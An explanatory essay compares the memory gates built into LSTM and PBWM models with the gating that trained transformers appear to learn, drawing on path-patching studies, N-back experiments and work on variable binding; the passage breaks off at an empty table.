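# Do trained neural networks develop the gating and memory mechanisms that brain-inspired architectures were built to have?

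## The question, and the gates that designers built

Gating in a neural network means using one signal to control another. The network computes the controlling signal, called a gate, from its current input and state, then multiplies it with the other signal. A gate near 1 lets the other signal through, a gate near 0 blocks it, and a gate in between weakens it. Engineers built gates for controlling memory into the long short-term memory network (LSTM) in 1997. Neuroscientists also built them into models of the prefrontal cortex and the basal ganglia, brain regions that they link to working memory, which holds information briefly while someone uses it.

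Transformers, the networks behind large language models, have no gated working memory in their design, yet parts of trained transformers behave as if they had one. The question is how much of what earlier designers wrote in by hand also arises from gradient descent, the procedure that trains nearly all of these networks by adjusting their connection weights in small steps to reduce error. A mechanism is *built* if the designer wrote it into the architecture, and *emergent* if training produced it without the architecture prescribing it.

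Suppose a network reads a stream of names, one per step. A cue marks one of them, Ada, as the name to remember. Ben, Carla and dozens of other names follow without a cue, and then a question mark appears. The network must write "Ada" to memory, keep it there while the other names go by, and output it only at the question mark. An *input gate* controls what the network writes to memory, a *forget gate* controls what it keeps, and an *output gate* controls what it reads out.

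### Why a plain recurrent network loses the name

The simplest network with a memory is the plain recurrent network, which carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey of how neural networks hold state and how they learn, write its update as

$$h_t = \sigma(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b)$$

where $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_t$ the hidden state, $W_h$ and $W_x$ are matrices of learned weights, $b$ is a learned offset and $\sigma$ is a function that squashes its input into a fixed range. The formula has no separate control over writing. Ben enters the state through the same weights as Ada did, and shifts whatever trace Ada left there. Some settings of the weights might still hold Ada steady, but training has to find them.

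It usually doesn't, because the error shrinks as it is passed back through the sequence. The standard training method, backpropagation through time, starts with the error at the question mark and passes it back one step at a time to the moment when Ada came in. For a single unit with a connection to itself, each step back multiplies the error by $f'(net) \cdot w$, the slope of the squashing function times the weight of the connection. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) works out the effect, building on Hochreiter's 1991 analysis. The slope of the usual squashing function, the logistic sigmoid, is never more than 0.25. With a weight of 2, the error at least halves at every step, and after twenty names less than a millionth of it is left. The weights that should have stored Ada therefore get almost no signal, while those that deal with the last name or two get plenty.

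Larger weights don't solve the problem, because they push the unit towards the flat ends of the curve, where the slope falls faster than the weight grows. A higher learning rate doesn't help either, because it scales near and distant errors equally. If the factor exceeds 1 at every step, as it can with linear units, the error explodes instead.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tested a task very close to the name task. Their two sequences differed only in their first and last symbols, which were both x in one and both y in the other, so a network could predict the last symbol only by retaining the first. A plain recurrent network trained with real-time recurrent learning, another standard method of the time, succeeded in seven of nine trials when the delay was four steps and in none when it was ten.

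### The LSTM: gates as a repair for error signals

To keep the error from shrinking or growing, the factor $f'(net) \cdot w$ has to equal exactly 1. The easy way to get this is a linear unit with a self-connection of weight 1. Such a unit copies its value from each step to the next, and the error travels back through it unchanged. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber called it the constant error carousel.

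On its own the carousel works only for simple problems, and what goes wrong explains why the LSTM has gates. Consider the weight that leads into the unit. Training pulls it up so that Ada gets stored, and then pulls it down so that Ben does not disturb what is there. One fixed number can't do both. The outgoing weight has the same trouble: it has to deliver Ada at the question and keep Ada from interfering with everything the network does before that. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber therefore let the access vary with the context. They put one multiplying unit in front of the carousel and another behind it:

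$$s(t) = s(t-1) + in(t) \cdot g(net(t)), \qquad y(t) = out(t) \cdot h(s(t))$$

Here $s$ is the stored value, $in$ and $out$ are the input and output gates, $y$ is what the rest of the network receives, and $g$ and $h$ keep the numbers within bounds.

This first LSTM had no forget gate, so it could cancel an old value in its memory only by adding the opposite. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber noticed that the stored value would drift if the inputs were mostly positive or mostly negative, and they reset the network's activity after each sequence. *Learning to Forget* (Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins, 2000) dealt with sequences that run into one another without resets. The original LSTM failed on these continual versions of the benchmark problems, but an LSTM with a forget gate, a third gate that acts on the memory itself, solved them easily.

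That gives the form in use since:

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_i), \quad f_t = \sigma(W_f[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_f), \quad o_t = \sigma(W_o[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_o)$$

$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(W_c[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_c)$$

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The brackets join the previous hidden state and the current input into one vector. The gates $i_t$, $f_t$ and $o_t$ take values between 0 and 1. $\tilde{c}_t$ is the candidate for storage, $c_t$ is the memory cell, and $\odot$ is element-wise multiplication.

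Suppose a cell holds 0.9, which stands for Ada, and Ben arrives without a cue, with a candidate value of −0.7. If the sums inside the sigmoids are −4 for the input gate, 4 for the forget gate and −3 for the output gate, the gate values are 0.018, 0.982 and 0.047. The new cell value is 0.982 × 0.9 + 0.018 × (−0.7) = 0.871, so the cell still stores Ada. The output is 0.047 × tanh(0.871) = 0.033, so very little of the stored value reaches the rest of the network. If Ben had come with a cue that swapped the values of the input and forget gates, the new cell value would have been 0.018 × 0.9 + 0.982 × (−0.7) = −0.671, and Ben would have replaced Ada. The output gate opens at the question mark. If Ada is still stored and the gate's value is 0.95, the output is 0.95 × tanh(0.871) = 0.67.

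On the two-sequence task, the LSTM succeeded in every trial at a delay of 100 steps. In a harder version with hundreds of distracting symbols at random positions, it handled a delay of 1,000 steps.

Designers built the gates, but the networks still had to learn how to use them. In one of the 1997 experiments, the network had to report the order in which two widely separated symbols had appeared. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber describe one possible solution in which a first block of cells stores the first symbol and shuts its input gate. A second block, which receives signals from the first, then takes in the next symbol. More typical solutions used a single block. They also warn that early in training, a network tends to use its memory cells as constant offsets and stores nothing over time. Some tasks did not need every gate. The network performed well on the two-sequence task without an output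 gate, but it could not learn a grammar quickly without one, because the half-learned long-range memory disturbed the easy short-range predictions.

### PBWM: stripes, gates and reward

Randall O'Reilly and Michael Frank came to gates through a problem in neuroscience. According to theories of the prefrontal cortex, it controls what working memory holds, but this leaves open what controls the prefrontal cortex. Often the answer amounts to a homunculus, a little person inside the head who makes the decisions. In *Making working memory work* (2006), they tried to replace the homunculus with a learning mechanism, in a model called PBWM (prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia working memory).

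The model splits the work between regions. The simulated prefrontal cortex holds information by keeping its neurons active. These neurons form clusters called "stripes", which the model can update separately, so one stripe can take in new content while the others keep theirs. Kriete and Noelle (2011) describe the stripes as generic pools that can each hold whatever filler the task requires. The simulated basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, operate the gates. A stripe's gate is normally closed, so the stripe keeps its content. When "Go" neurons for that stripe fire, they lift the inhibition on a loop through the thalamus and let in the current input. "NoGo" neurons oppose this. In the name task, a Go for one stripe at the cue would store Ada, and without a Go for Ben, his name would not be stored.

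One PBWM gate thus combines the functions of two LSTM gates. When closed, it keeps the old content and ignores the new, and when open, it replaces the old with the new. It also acts on a whole stripe at once. The 1997 LSTM has a roughly similar arrangement, in which blocks of memory cells share an input gate and an output gate.

The two designs learn differently. An LSTM gate is a smooth function, so gradient descent can adjust its value slightly, say from 0.4 to 0.5. PBWM has to learn from reward whether a gating action was useful, and the reward comes only after the answer, long after Ada was stored. According to LibreTexts' *The PBWM Computational Model*, a separate component named PVLV helps by supplying brief dopamine signals that train the gating. The model still has to work out which of several stripes, and which of many moments, led to the reward. *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal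 Gating Operations When Trained on Human Working Memory* (Soni, Traylor and colleagues, 2026) traces capacity limits in such models to this difficulty. As the number of items grows, it gets harder to learn which gating operations work, even when there are enough stripes to hold everything.

PBWM, like the LSTM, gained a gate after its original version. Kriete and Noelle ran simulations with the 2006 model to test whether it could handle familiar parts in new combinations. They concluded that this also requires an output gate, which lets only a few stored components influence the rest of the brain at a time. Later versions of PBWM have separate stripes for maintenance and output.

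The stripes add an address to the LSTM's scheme. Soni and colleagues use the example of being introduced to several people and later needing the name that goes with one particular face. Each name has to be stored under something that can be used to retrieve it, such as a face, a position or a label like "register 0". This is *role-addressable* memory, and a model with separately gated stripes can learn it by giving each role its own stripe. An LSTM might learn to reserve different cells for different roles, but nothing in its equations singles out that solution.

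### Where the biology came in

The 1997 argument for the LSTM rests on problems in training networks. The carousel keeps error signals from vanishing, and the gates are there because a single weight cannot both store new information and protect what is already stored. People nevertheless often describe the LSTM as brain-inspired, and Soni and colleagues list it among architectures loosely inspired by how humans process language. Al Mubasher and Awad, who grade network families by how far biology constrains their design, rate the LSTM a "functional analogy", the grade for designs that engineers would have adopted anyway and whose likeness to the brain was noticed afterwards.

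Neuroscientists proposed the biological interpretations later. Costa, Shillingford and colleagues (2017), in *Cortical microcircuits as gated-recurrent neural networks*, list half a dozen works that had proposed the LSTM as a model of working memory or of some brain area, beginning with O'Reilly and Frank in 2006. They complain that none of these works matched the parts of the LSTM to the parts of a known circuit, so they did this themselves. In their mapping, the memory cell is a group of strongly interconnected pyramidal cells in layer 5 of the cortex, the input gate is a set of inhibitory neurons in layer 2/3 or layer 4, and further inhibitory neurons gate the output.

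The map required a change to the equations. Inhibitory neurons, to a first approximation, subtract from the activity of their targets, where the LSTM's gates multiply. Costa and colleagues therefore built a variant, the subLSTM:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + z_t - i_t, \qquad h_t = \sigma(c_t) - o_t$$

where $z_t$ is the incoming content. A multiplying gate at zero blocks any input whatever. A subtracting gate has to match what it blocks: an $i_t$ of 0.7 cancels a $z_t$ of 0.7 exactly, but lets 0.2 through if $z_t$ happens to be 0.9. Strictly speaking it isn't a gate in the sense of a multiplying signal at all, although the forget gate in the same equation still is. (A second variant replaces even that one with a fixed rate of decay, which Costa and colleagues consider more realistic.) Subtraction has an advantage in training. In an LSTM a closed gate also blocks the error signal on its way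 back, since the gate's value appears as a factor in the gradient. In the subLSTM that factor drops out.

Researchers disagree somewhat about the biology here. Al Mubasher and Awad compare LSTM gates to shunting inhibition, in which a neuron's membrane becomes leakier and its inputs have less influence, an effect that looks like multiplication. Costa and colleagues had already addressed this idea, arguing that shunting acts multiplicatively on the membrane voltage but subtractively on the firing rate, which is what their model describes.

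The subLSTM performed about as well as the LSTM at predicting text and at classifying handwritten digits presented one pixel at a time. This makes it plausible that a cortical circuit could do this kind of work, but it isn't evidence that the cortex does. Costa and colleagues present the map as a source of hypotheses for experiments. *ORGaNICs* (Heeger and Mackey, 2018) offers another such theory, which covers working memory in both brains and machines.

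The LSTM was designed to solve a problem with gradients, and PBWM to solve a problem about executive control, but the two designs have similar parts. Because the LSTM's designers did not copy the brain, this similarity is some reason to think that managing a memory calls for such parts, whoever or whatever does the designing. It is a limited reason, because O'Reilly and Frank knew about the LSTM when they wrote about PBWM.

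### What a transformer has instead

A transformer reads text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps vectors for every token instead of compressing the past into one state. Ada's name therefore can't fade or be overwritten as it can in a recurrent network. Her token is still available fifty names later, as long as it is within the stretch of text the model can take in, but the model still has to pick it out from the others.

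At each token position runs a vector called the *residual stream*. It starts as a representation of the token itself, and every layer adds its output to it. Information moves between positions through *attention heads*. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the results into weights, and returns the weighted sum of the values:

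$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. If the query at the question mark gets a score of 4 with Ada's key and 0 with Ben's and Carla's, the weights are about 0.965, 0.018 and 0.018. The head then adds a vector, almost entirely Ada's value, to the stream at the question mark. A layer runs several heads side by side, each with its own matrices, and later layers build their queries, keys and values from what earlier layers added.

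An attention weight depends on the current input and multiplies another signal, so a transformer could learn to use it as a gate. Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024) describe how training might produce this in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations When Trained on Human Working Memory*, which is also the title of a later paper by Soni and colleagues. A key could carry a mark indicating whether its token is worth remembering and in what role, which would amount to input gating. A query could match one such mark, which would amount to output gating. The attention formula doesn't require either. The matrices start out random, and a head can just as well learn to attend to the previous token.

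Many current language models are transformers with a built-in multiplying gate, but the gate does not control memory. It is in the feed-forward layers, which most transformers have between their attention layers and which process each position separately. The gated versions of these layers compute two different projections of the same vector and multiply one by a nonlinear function of the other. This affects what the layer does with the current vector, but it does not hold a value from one token to the next. The standard transformer therefore still lacks a gated memory. Some of its rivals do have a recurrent state with built-in control over what enters. Al Mubasher and Awad discuss two of them: Mamba, in which the strength of writing and reading depends on the input, and xLSTM, a descendant of the LSTM. Studying whether gating emerges in networks like these requires first separating out the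 gating that their designers built in.

### Path patching

A head can put a large weight on a token without the answer depending on it, so attention weights alone are not enough to identify an emergent gate. Path patching tests for that dependence by changing signals inside the network. The researcher starts with two inputs that differ in a single token and have different correct answers. In the clean input, Ada comes with the instruction "store" and Ben with "ignore", so the answer is Ada. In the corrupted input, both names come with "store", so the answer is Ben, the latest stored name. The researcher runs the network on both inputs and records its internal signals. The researcher then runs the clean input again, but replaces the signal from one component, the sender, to another, the receiver, with the one recorded on the corrupted input. The sender might be a head in the first layer and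 the receiver the keys of a head in the second. Every signal off this path keeps its clean value, and the network recomputes only what comes after the receiver. If the answer changes to Ben, the path carries the difference between "store" and "ignore". If the answer stays Ada, either the path does not carry that information or a second route carries it as well, and the researcher has to patch both to find out.

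## Choosing what to store and what to read: gating in small trained transformers

Michael Frank, one of the two designers of PBWM, and Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist, both at Brown University, suspected that ChatGPT had acquired some form of input and output gating, although nobody had built any into it (Carney Institute for Brain Science, 2024). To check, their group trained very small transformers on a task that calls for gating, because small networks are much easier to analyse than ChatGPT. *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations* (Traylor, Merullo and colleagues, 2024) analyses one such network in detail. An extended version under the same title (Soni, Traylor and colleagues, 2026) includes control experiments that show when gating fails to appear.

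### The reference-back task

The task comes from a test for PBWM called SIR-2 (store, ignore, recall). A network has to store two items under two separate cues, ignore distractors, and produce either item when its recall cue appears. The order is unpredictable, so the network must store and read the items separately. According to *Analogous computations in working memory input, output and motor gating* (Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank, 2021), models without selective gating cannot solve SIR-2.

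SIR-2 did not suit experiments with people, so Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank adapted the reference-back task. *Working memory updating for free items and for item-to-context bindings* describes the original version, in which people remember one letter at a time and so never have to choose which memory to read. The new version, reference-back-2, has two categories, letters and symbols. People see one item at a time and say whether it matches the last red-framed item of the same category. If the new item has a red frame, they must also remember it in place of the old one, while keeping what they remember from the other category. If it has a blue frame, they only compare. People answered more slowly when the frame color or the category changed from one item to the next. PBWM predicts both delays, because in the model a switch at a gate causes a brief conflict between the old content and the new.

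Traylor and colleagues turned this into text. Each step has four tokens: an instruction (Store or Ignore), a register (Reg0 or Reg1), a symbol and the answer. The network first has to say whether the symbol is the same as the one in the register. Then, if the instruction was Store, the symbol goes into the register. The real symbols were arbitrary tokens. With names in their place, and with Dora in Reg0 and Emil in Reg1 at the start, a four-step sequence could look like this:

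| Step | Input | Reg0, Reg1 before | Correct answer | Reg0, Reg1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Store Reg0 Ada | Dora, Emil | different | Ada, Emil |
| 2 | Store Reg1 Ben | Ada, Emil | different | Ada, Ben |
| 3 | Store Reg1 Carla | Ada, Ben | different | Ada, Carla |
| 4 | Ignore Reg1 Carla | Ada, Carla | same | Ada, Carla |

The network receives the inputs and the earlier answers, but not the contents of the registers. The answer at step 4 depends on several earlier tokens. If the instruction at step 3 had been Ignore, Reg1 would still contain Ben, and the answer would be "different". The answer would also be "different" if step 4 had specified Reg0, because the comparison would then be with Ada.

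A network can get most answers right by using a shortcut. About two thirds of the answers are "different", so a network that always answers "different" scores 66%. The best shortcut that Traylor and colleagues tried scores 80%. It answers "same" whenever the sequence contains a step that stored the same symbol in the same register, so it fails when a later symbol has replaced the earlier one. If step 4 had named Ben, for example, the shortcut would answer "same", although Carla had already replaced Ben.

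### What the network learned

The network had two layers with two attention heads each. It had no feed-forward layers or layer normalisation, so almost all its computation had to happen in those four heads. It trained 60 times on the same 100,000 ten-step sequences, and only its answers counted towards the error, much as PBWM is rewarded for its responses. After a small search over training settings, Traylor and colleagues chose a network that got every answer right on 1,000 new sequences and examined its internal workings.

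The first layer, layer 0, gathers the information in each step into one vector. Initially, the vector at the token "Carla" represents only Carla, and the instruction and register are in the two tokens before it. The heads of layer 0 copy the instruction and register into this vector, so that it represents the combination of Store, Reg1 and Carla. In this layer, 85.8% of the attention stays within the step.

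Layer 1 makes its keys from these combined vectors. When the network has to answer at step 4, layer 1 compares that step's query with the keys of the earlier steps, and 70.2% of the attention goes to the step that last stored something in the relevant register. Averaged over the test sequences, layer 1 gives 86.8% of its attention to steps with Store and 0.4% to steps with Ignore. It gives 92.5% to steps with the right register and 3.3% to steps with the wrong one.

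A made-up calculation shows how a single attention score can select by instruction and by register at once. Suppose an earlier step gets 4 points if its register matches the query, 2 more if it is the latest step, and −6 if its instruction was Ignore. At step 4 (leaving the current step aside) Ada scores 0, Ben 4 and Carla 6. Softmax turns this into weights of 0.002, 0.119 and 0.879. If step 3 had said Ignore, Carla's score would fall to 0, and Ben would get 0.965 of the attention. Because softmax exponentiates the scores,

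$$e^{a+b} = e^a \cdot e^b$$

adding −6 to a score multiplies the item's share by $e^{-6}$, or about 0.0025, before softmax rescales the weights to sum to 1. The Ignore mark in the key then works as a multiplying gate, whichever register the query names.

Traylor and colleagues then used path patching to find what the answers depend on. They altered one token, recorded the output of both heads in layer 0, and fed it into only the keys or only the queries of layer 1. Their test cases have the same structure as the four steps above.

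When they changed Store to Ignore at step 3 and patched only the keys of that step, attention moved away from Carla and the answer became "different". When they changed the register at step 3 from Reg1 to Reg0, again patching only the keys, attention moved to Ben, now the latest entry in Reg1, and the answer was again "different". The same change at step 2 had no effect, as expected, because Carla had already replaced Ben.

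For the queries, Soni and colleagues changed the register at step 4 from Reg1 to Reg0. Attention shifted from Carla to Ada, and the answer became "different". When they also replaced Ada with Carla at step 1, the answer went back to "same", so the network was comparing the current name with whatever Reg0 contained. All of these patches had the expected effect on every test sequence. They attribute this unusually clean result to the task, which is simple and has no noise.

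Changing the instruction or the symbol in the query did not change attention. The network goes to the register and compares the symbol it finds there with the one in the query, rather than searching for an earlier Carla and then checking its register. No change to the query made the network attend to an ignored step.

Traylor and colleagues conclude that the keys act as input gates and as addresses, and the queries as output gates. The timing supports this. In this kind of transformer, Carla's key depends only on tokens up to and including her own, so whether she counts as stored, and where, is settled when her token arrives, as it is with an input gate. The network computes the query only when it has to produce an answer.

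The comparison with PBWM is less exact for stripes, the separate groups of neurons that hold the items. Soni and colleagues compare stripes with attention heads in one place and with key vectors in another. The experiments support the comparison with key vectors, since the patches always covered both heads together and could not have shown one head serving Reg0 and the other Reg1. An address in PBWM is a group of neurons, whereas in the trained transformer it is a label in an item's key, and any number of items can carry the same label. Ben and Carla both have keys that encode Store and Reg1, and the network has to select the later of the two. It does so reliably, but neither version of the study explains how.

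### Good scores without the gates

Traylor and colleagues chose the network they analyzed for its perfect score. To see how typical it was, they trained 20 more with different random starting weights. Five got every answer right. The other 15 scored between 94% and 99.99%, with a mean of 97.72%.

They then used the patches to test gating. The input-gate test changes the relevant Store to Ignore and patches only the keys, and the output-gate test changes the register in the question and patches only the query. A network passes on a sequence if its answer changes to fit the altered input. Of the five perfect networks, three reached 100% on both tests less than halfway through training. Many of the 15 others failed, with scores as low as 49%.

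So a network can do the task very well without this kind of gate. Even the weakest of the 20 scored far above the 80% that the best shortcut achieves. Nobody knows what the networks that failed the tests were doing, though Traylor and colleagues suspect a brittle mixture of rules of thumb. Some of these networks may also have had gates elsewhere that the tests missed, since the tests check only for the kind found in the first network. For instance, a head could attend to ignored items but give them values close to zero. That would keep them out of the answer just as well, and the key test would not detect it.

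In many of the networks, the error dropped suddenly during training, and the scores on both patching tests rose steeply at the same time. Traylor and colleagues interpret this as the moment when the network discovers gating, and compare it with people, whose errors also fall abruptly when they discover a hierarchical rule. The shared timing makes this interpretation plausible, but it doesn't show that the gates caused the drop in error.

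### Taking away the need for gates

If a transformer learns gating only because the task requires it, it should not learn gating on an easier task. Soni and colleagues tested this with two "split-set" versions of the task, modelled on earlier experiments in which PBWM lost most of its advantage over other recurrent networks.

In the full task, any symbol can appear with either register and either instruction. In the first control, the *ignore-separated* version, each register has its own symbols and the ignored symbols form a third group, as if Reg0 received only people, Reg1 only cities, and every ignored item was a colour. The symbol alone then determines the register and the instruction, so the network can learn to always disregard colours. In the *ignore-integrated* version, the registers still have separate symbols, but the ignored items come from those same groups. Paris may come with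 Store in one step and Ignore in another, so the network has to use the instruction. It still doesn't need the register token, because Paris always belongs to Reg1.

The results of the patching tests matched the predictions of this analysis. Networks trained on the full task learned both gates, those trained on the ignore-integrated version learned only the input gate, and those trained on the ignore-separated version learned neither. All of them had the same architecture, with the same keys, queries and softmax.

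This is the study's best evidence that the task shapes the mechanism, because each gate disappears when the task stops requiring it. The result for the output gate is less certain, however, because the test changes the register token in the query. A network that has learned to use the kind of symbol ("city") as the address instead of the register ("Reg1") will not react to that change, but it may still be selecting the right item from memory. The controls clearly lack an address that is independent of the content, which is what a register is.

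### New combinations of symbol and register

An address that doesn't depend on the content should also work for contents it has never been paired with. Soni and colleagues held back some pairings during training, so that a symbol might appear with Reg0 but never with Reg1, and then tested the networks on a mix of familiar and unfamiliar pairings.

| Training | Familiar pairings | Unseen pairings |
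|---|---|---|
| Full task, 5% of symbols held out | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Full task, 60% of symbols held out | 99.3% | 95.3% |
| Ignore-integrated control | 94.6% | 77.2% |
| Ignore-separated control | 80.8% | 88.6% |

The networks with both gates handled new pairings almost as well as old ones. With 5% of pairings held out, each register was still paired with 49 symbols in training, compared with only 25 in the ignore-integrated control, and the smaller variety alone might have hurt generalisation. The 60% condition addresses this by reducing the number to 35, which is still more than 25, and accuracy stayed at 95.3%. The figures also imply a pool of about 50 symbols, so at least 20 of them still appeared in both registers. This gave the network plenty of evidence that symbols and registers are independent, which the split-set networks lacked.

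The two control results are harder to explain. The ignore-separated networks, which had no gate, scored 88.6% on unseen pairings, while the ignore-integrated networks, which had an input gate, scored 77.2%. The networks without a gate also did worse on familiar pairings than on new ones. Soni and colleagues think these networks had memorised so much that the mere presence of unfamiliar material disrupted their performance, and leave the odd ordering for later work. Networks with both gates generalised well here, but the table gives no evidence that one gate is better than none.

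Traylor and colleagues noted in 2024 that they had not tested how robust the mechanism was. They pointed to a worrying result from 2023, when Liu and colleagues found that similar transformers trained on a memory task with one register and two symbols did well on familiar data but struggled with data unlike their training set. Soni and colleagues partly fill this gap by showing that the gates carry over to new pairings. They did not test symbols that the network had never seen, and they leave the effect of sequence length to future work.

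### A third register

People can hold about three or four items in working memory. In PBWM, this limit comes from the difficulty of learning to use the gates rather than from a lack of room. Soni and Frank (2025), in *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*, describe a version of the model that learns to store several items in the same stripe (a group of prefrontal neurons), with some loss of precision. Networks that had only a few stripes but could combine items in this way did better than networks with a separate stripe for every item. Extra stripes make the gates harder to learn because the model has more places to choose from when it stores an item and when it retrieves it, and learning to do one doesn't help until the model has also learned to do the other.

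If learning is the bottleneck, a transformer should run into it too, even though it can access every earlier token. Soni and colleagues therefore added a third register. Accuracy levelled off at 95.4%, compared with an average of around 98% for the two-register networks, and training for twice as long didn't help. A drop of two or three points seems small for a capacity limit, but it is still notable that a third register caused the network any trouble.

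Practice with two registers made a third much easier to learn. Networks that had first learned the ordinary two-register task passed 95% on the new one within a few epochs (passes through the training data) and ended with the best scores on the gating tests. Networks that had first trained on the split-set version improved far less. The experiment used 22 random starts for each condition. Both groups had extra training and already knew the symbols and the format, so the first group had apparently carried over a way of managing registers. PBWM's designers would explain the result the same way.

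### Do keys and queries gate by construction?

Attention always multiplies values by weights, so one could argue that every transformer has gates and that the Brown group found only ordinary attention. Soni and colleagues acknowledge that LSTM gates are also simple multiplications.

The paper answers with the split-set experiment, in which attention is present but the gates are not. The architecture supplies the multiplication, but the network has to learn a rule such as "block whatever came with Ignore". The 20 random starts also support this, since several networks with the same architecture and training data scored well without passing the gating tests.

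The key acts as an input gate and the query as an output gate, even though an attention score is the product of the two and neither has any effect without the other. Patching a key makes one item unavailable, while patching a query sends attention to another item that is still available. A more specific version of the complaint is that the dependence between key and query makes these labels arbitrary. Soni and colleagues reply that brains have the same dependence, since nothing can be read out of working memory that never went in.

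Both replies are convincing, but they leave open how much the architecture helped. Soni and colleagues say that transformers are well suited to learning role-addressable gates. A transformer already has separate vectors for searching and for being found, so it has much less to learn in training than a plain recurrent network would. Its gating also still differs from an LSTM's. Softmax weights sum to 1, so closing the gate on Carla necessarily opens it wider for someone else, whereas an LSTM can close all its gates at once.

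### Is a context window a working memory?

The other objection is that a transformer still stores the items it ignores. An LSTM or a PBWM network that ignores Ben never stores him, but a transformer keeps Ben's token in its context window, the stretch of text that it can attend to, and gives it very little weight. In *The Giant Hippocampus*, Seol (2026) generalizes this point, arguing that transformers resemble the hippocampus, a brain structure that links the elements of an experience and retrieves them from partial cues, rather than working memory, which selects a few items, updates them, and protects them from interference. A context window only accumulates items, so making it longer gives the model more to consult without adding any control over what stays. Seol also says that attention has no separable gate, since the weights that rank the items belong to the same operation that retrieves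 them, and recommends giving AI systems a dedicated gating module and a dedicated working memory.

Soni and colleagues agree with much of the description. They write that transformers face no real storage limit on sequences of this length, and they too contrast working memory with the hippocampus, whose memory for past episodes has a high capacity but suffers from interference. But the lack of a storage limit is their reason for using a transformer. In a brain, the difficulty of holding items always comes with the difficulty of managing them. A transformer has only the second difficulty, so if gates appear there, the need to manage items is enough to produce them. Soni and colleagues add that the task still counts as a working-memory task, because the correct answer depends on what each register contains now and not on everything it has contained before.

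The patching results count against Seol's claim about separability, at least for this network. Its keys and queries belong to one operation, but changing the keys has a different effect from changing the queries. Seol is right about storage, as one of the patches shows. When Traylor and colleagues changed the register in Carla's key, the network's answer went back to Ben. In a PBWM stripe, or an LSTM cell with its forget gate closed, Carla would have overwritten Ben, and no later intervention could have recovered the name. The transformer had kept Ben and had only stopped reading him. Its "input gate" controls what later queries can retrieve, which has the same effect on the answers in this task as controlling what the network stores.

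Choosing what to read may not always be equivalent to choosing what to store, because stored items can interfere with one another. *Unable to Forget* (2025) tested this in language models with between 0.6 billion and more than 600 billion parameters. Retrieval accuracy fell with the logarithm of the amount of interfering material. The decline showed no sign of levelling off and did not depend on the length of the context window.

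Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, looked for where this goes wrong. Gong gave 15 pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters the N-back task, in which the model must indicate whether each letter in a sequence matches the one N places earlier. Median sensitivity fell from 2.57 for N = 1 to 0.91 for N = 4, where 0 means guessing and higher values mean the model separates matches from non-matches better. Most errors came from lures, letters that had appeared before but one place too early or too late, which people also mistake for matches. For N = 2, the models mistook a median of 79% of lures for matches, but only 4% of the other non-matches.

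The models' errors came more from other letters leaking into the decision than from attention to the wrong letter. When a model missed a real match, its most important heads had usually attended to the right letter. For N from 2 to 4, they had attended elsewhere in only 7 to 16% of these cases. Sharpening those heads' attention raised the median sensitivity by about 0.05. Gong then weakened the traces of all the other letters, removing half of the information about which letter each one was. This raised sensitivity in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N, by a median of 0.60.

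An input gate could not have kept the lures out, because in the N-back every letter becomes the one to compare with at some point. The models needed a more selective readout. In the Brown group's network, the queries depended on the register and not on the current symbol. The important heads in Gong's models instead seem to search by content, attending to wherever the current letter appeared before, which is why lures attract them. Information about the letter's position was available inside the models, even in most cases where a lure caused an error, but it had little influence on the answer.

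Soni and colleagues name the N-back among the tasks on which nobody has yet checked whether gating emerges. Gong trained small transformers on it from scratch. Performance fell as N grew with one layer, but not with two layers and a residual stream. The pretrained models have many more layers, so a lack of depth can't explain their difficulty with the task. Unlike the small networks, though, they were trained to predict text rather than to perform the N-back.

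## Binding contents to roles in language models

In the Brown group's task, the text labeled every item with its role, for example by putting the token Reg1 right before Carla. Ordinary text rarely does this. After reading "Ada lives in France. Ben lives in Thailand", a language model that has to say where Ben lives must link each person to the right country, although both countries are equally available in its context window. This linking is called *binding*.

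A role that can take any content, even one it has never had before, works like a variable in algebra, so researchers call filling it *variable binding*. People are good at it. *Indirection and symbol-like processing in the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia* (Kriete, Noelle and colleagues, 2013) gives the example "I want to desk you", in which readers take "desk" as a verb although they have never seen it used as one. A memory with a separate entry for every combination could not handle a new one, and it would also run out of room. According to *Rate-Coding Bundle Memory* (van Gils, Sommers and colleagues, 2026), just 25 concepts allow more than 33 million combinations.

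Computers solve the problem by *indirection*. A variable can hold a pointer, which is the address of some content, and the program follows the address to get that content. *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory* (Webb, Sinha and Cohen, 2020) defines indirection more generally as binding two representations and using one to refer to and retrieve the other. A role-addressable memory needs at least this ability, because looking up Reg1 has to return Carla.

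### Architectures built for binding

Kriete and colleagues added pointers to PBWM. Their network receives each word of a three-word sentence, such as "Bob ate steak", together with its role (agent, verb or patient). It then has to name the word that filled each role. Any of ten words can fill any role, so there are 1,000 possible sentences.

In the simpler versions of PBWM, the stripe for a role such as the patient stores the word that fills that role. The indirection version has separate stripes for words and roles, and the content of a role stripe determines which word stripe's output gate opens. For example, when "ate" arrives, word stripe 2 might store it, while the verb stripe stores only the address "stripe 2". When the question is about the verb, the verb stripe's output gate opens and the address reaches the simulated basal ganglia, which then open the output gate of stripe 2 to output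 "ate".

The researchers trained four networks on 200 of the sentences, until each got at least 95% right, and then tested them in three ways:

| Network | New sentences, every word familiar in its role | Words that never shared a sentence in training | Words never seen in that role |
|---|---|---|---|
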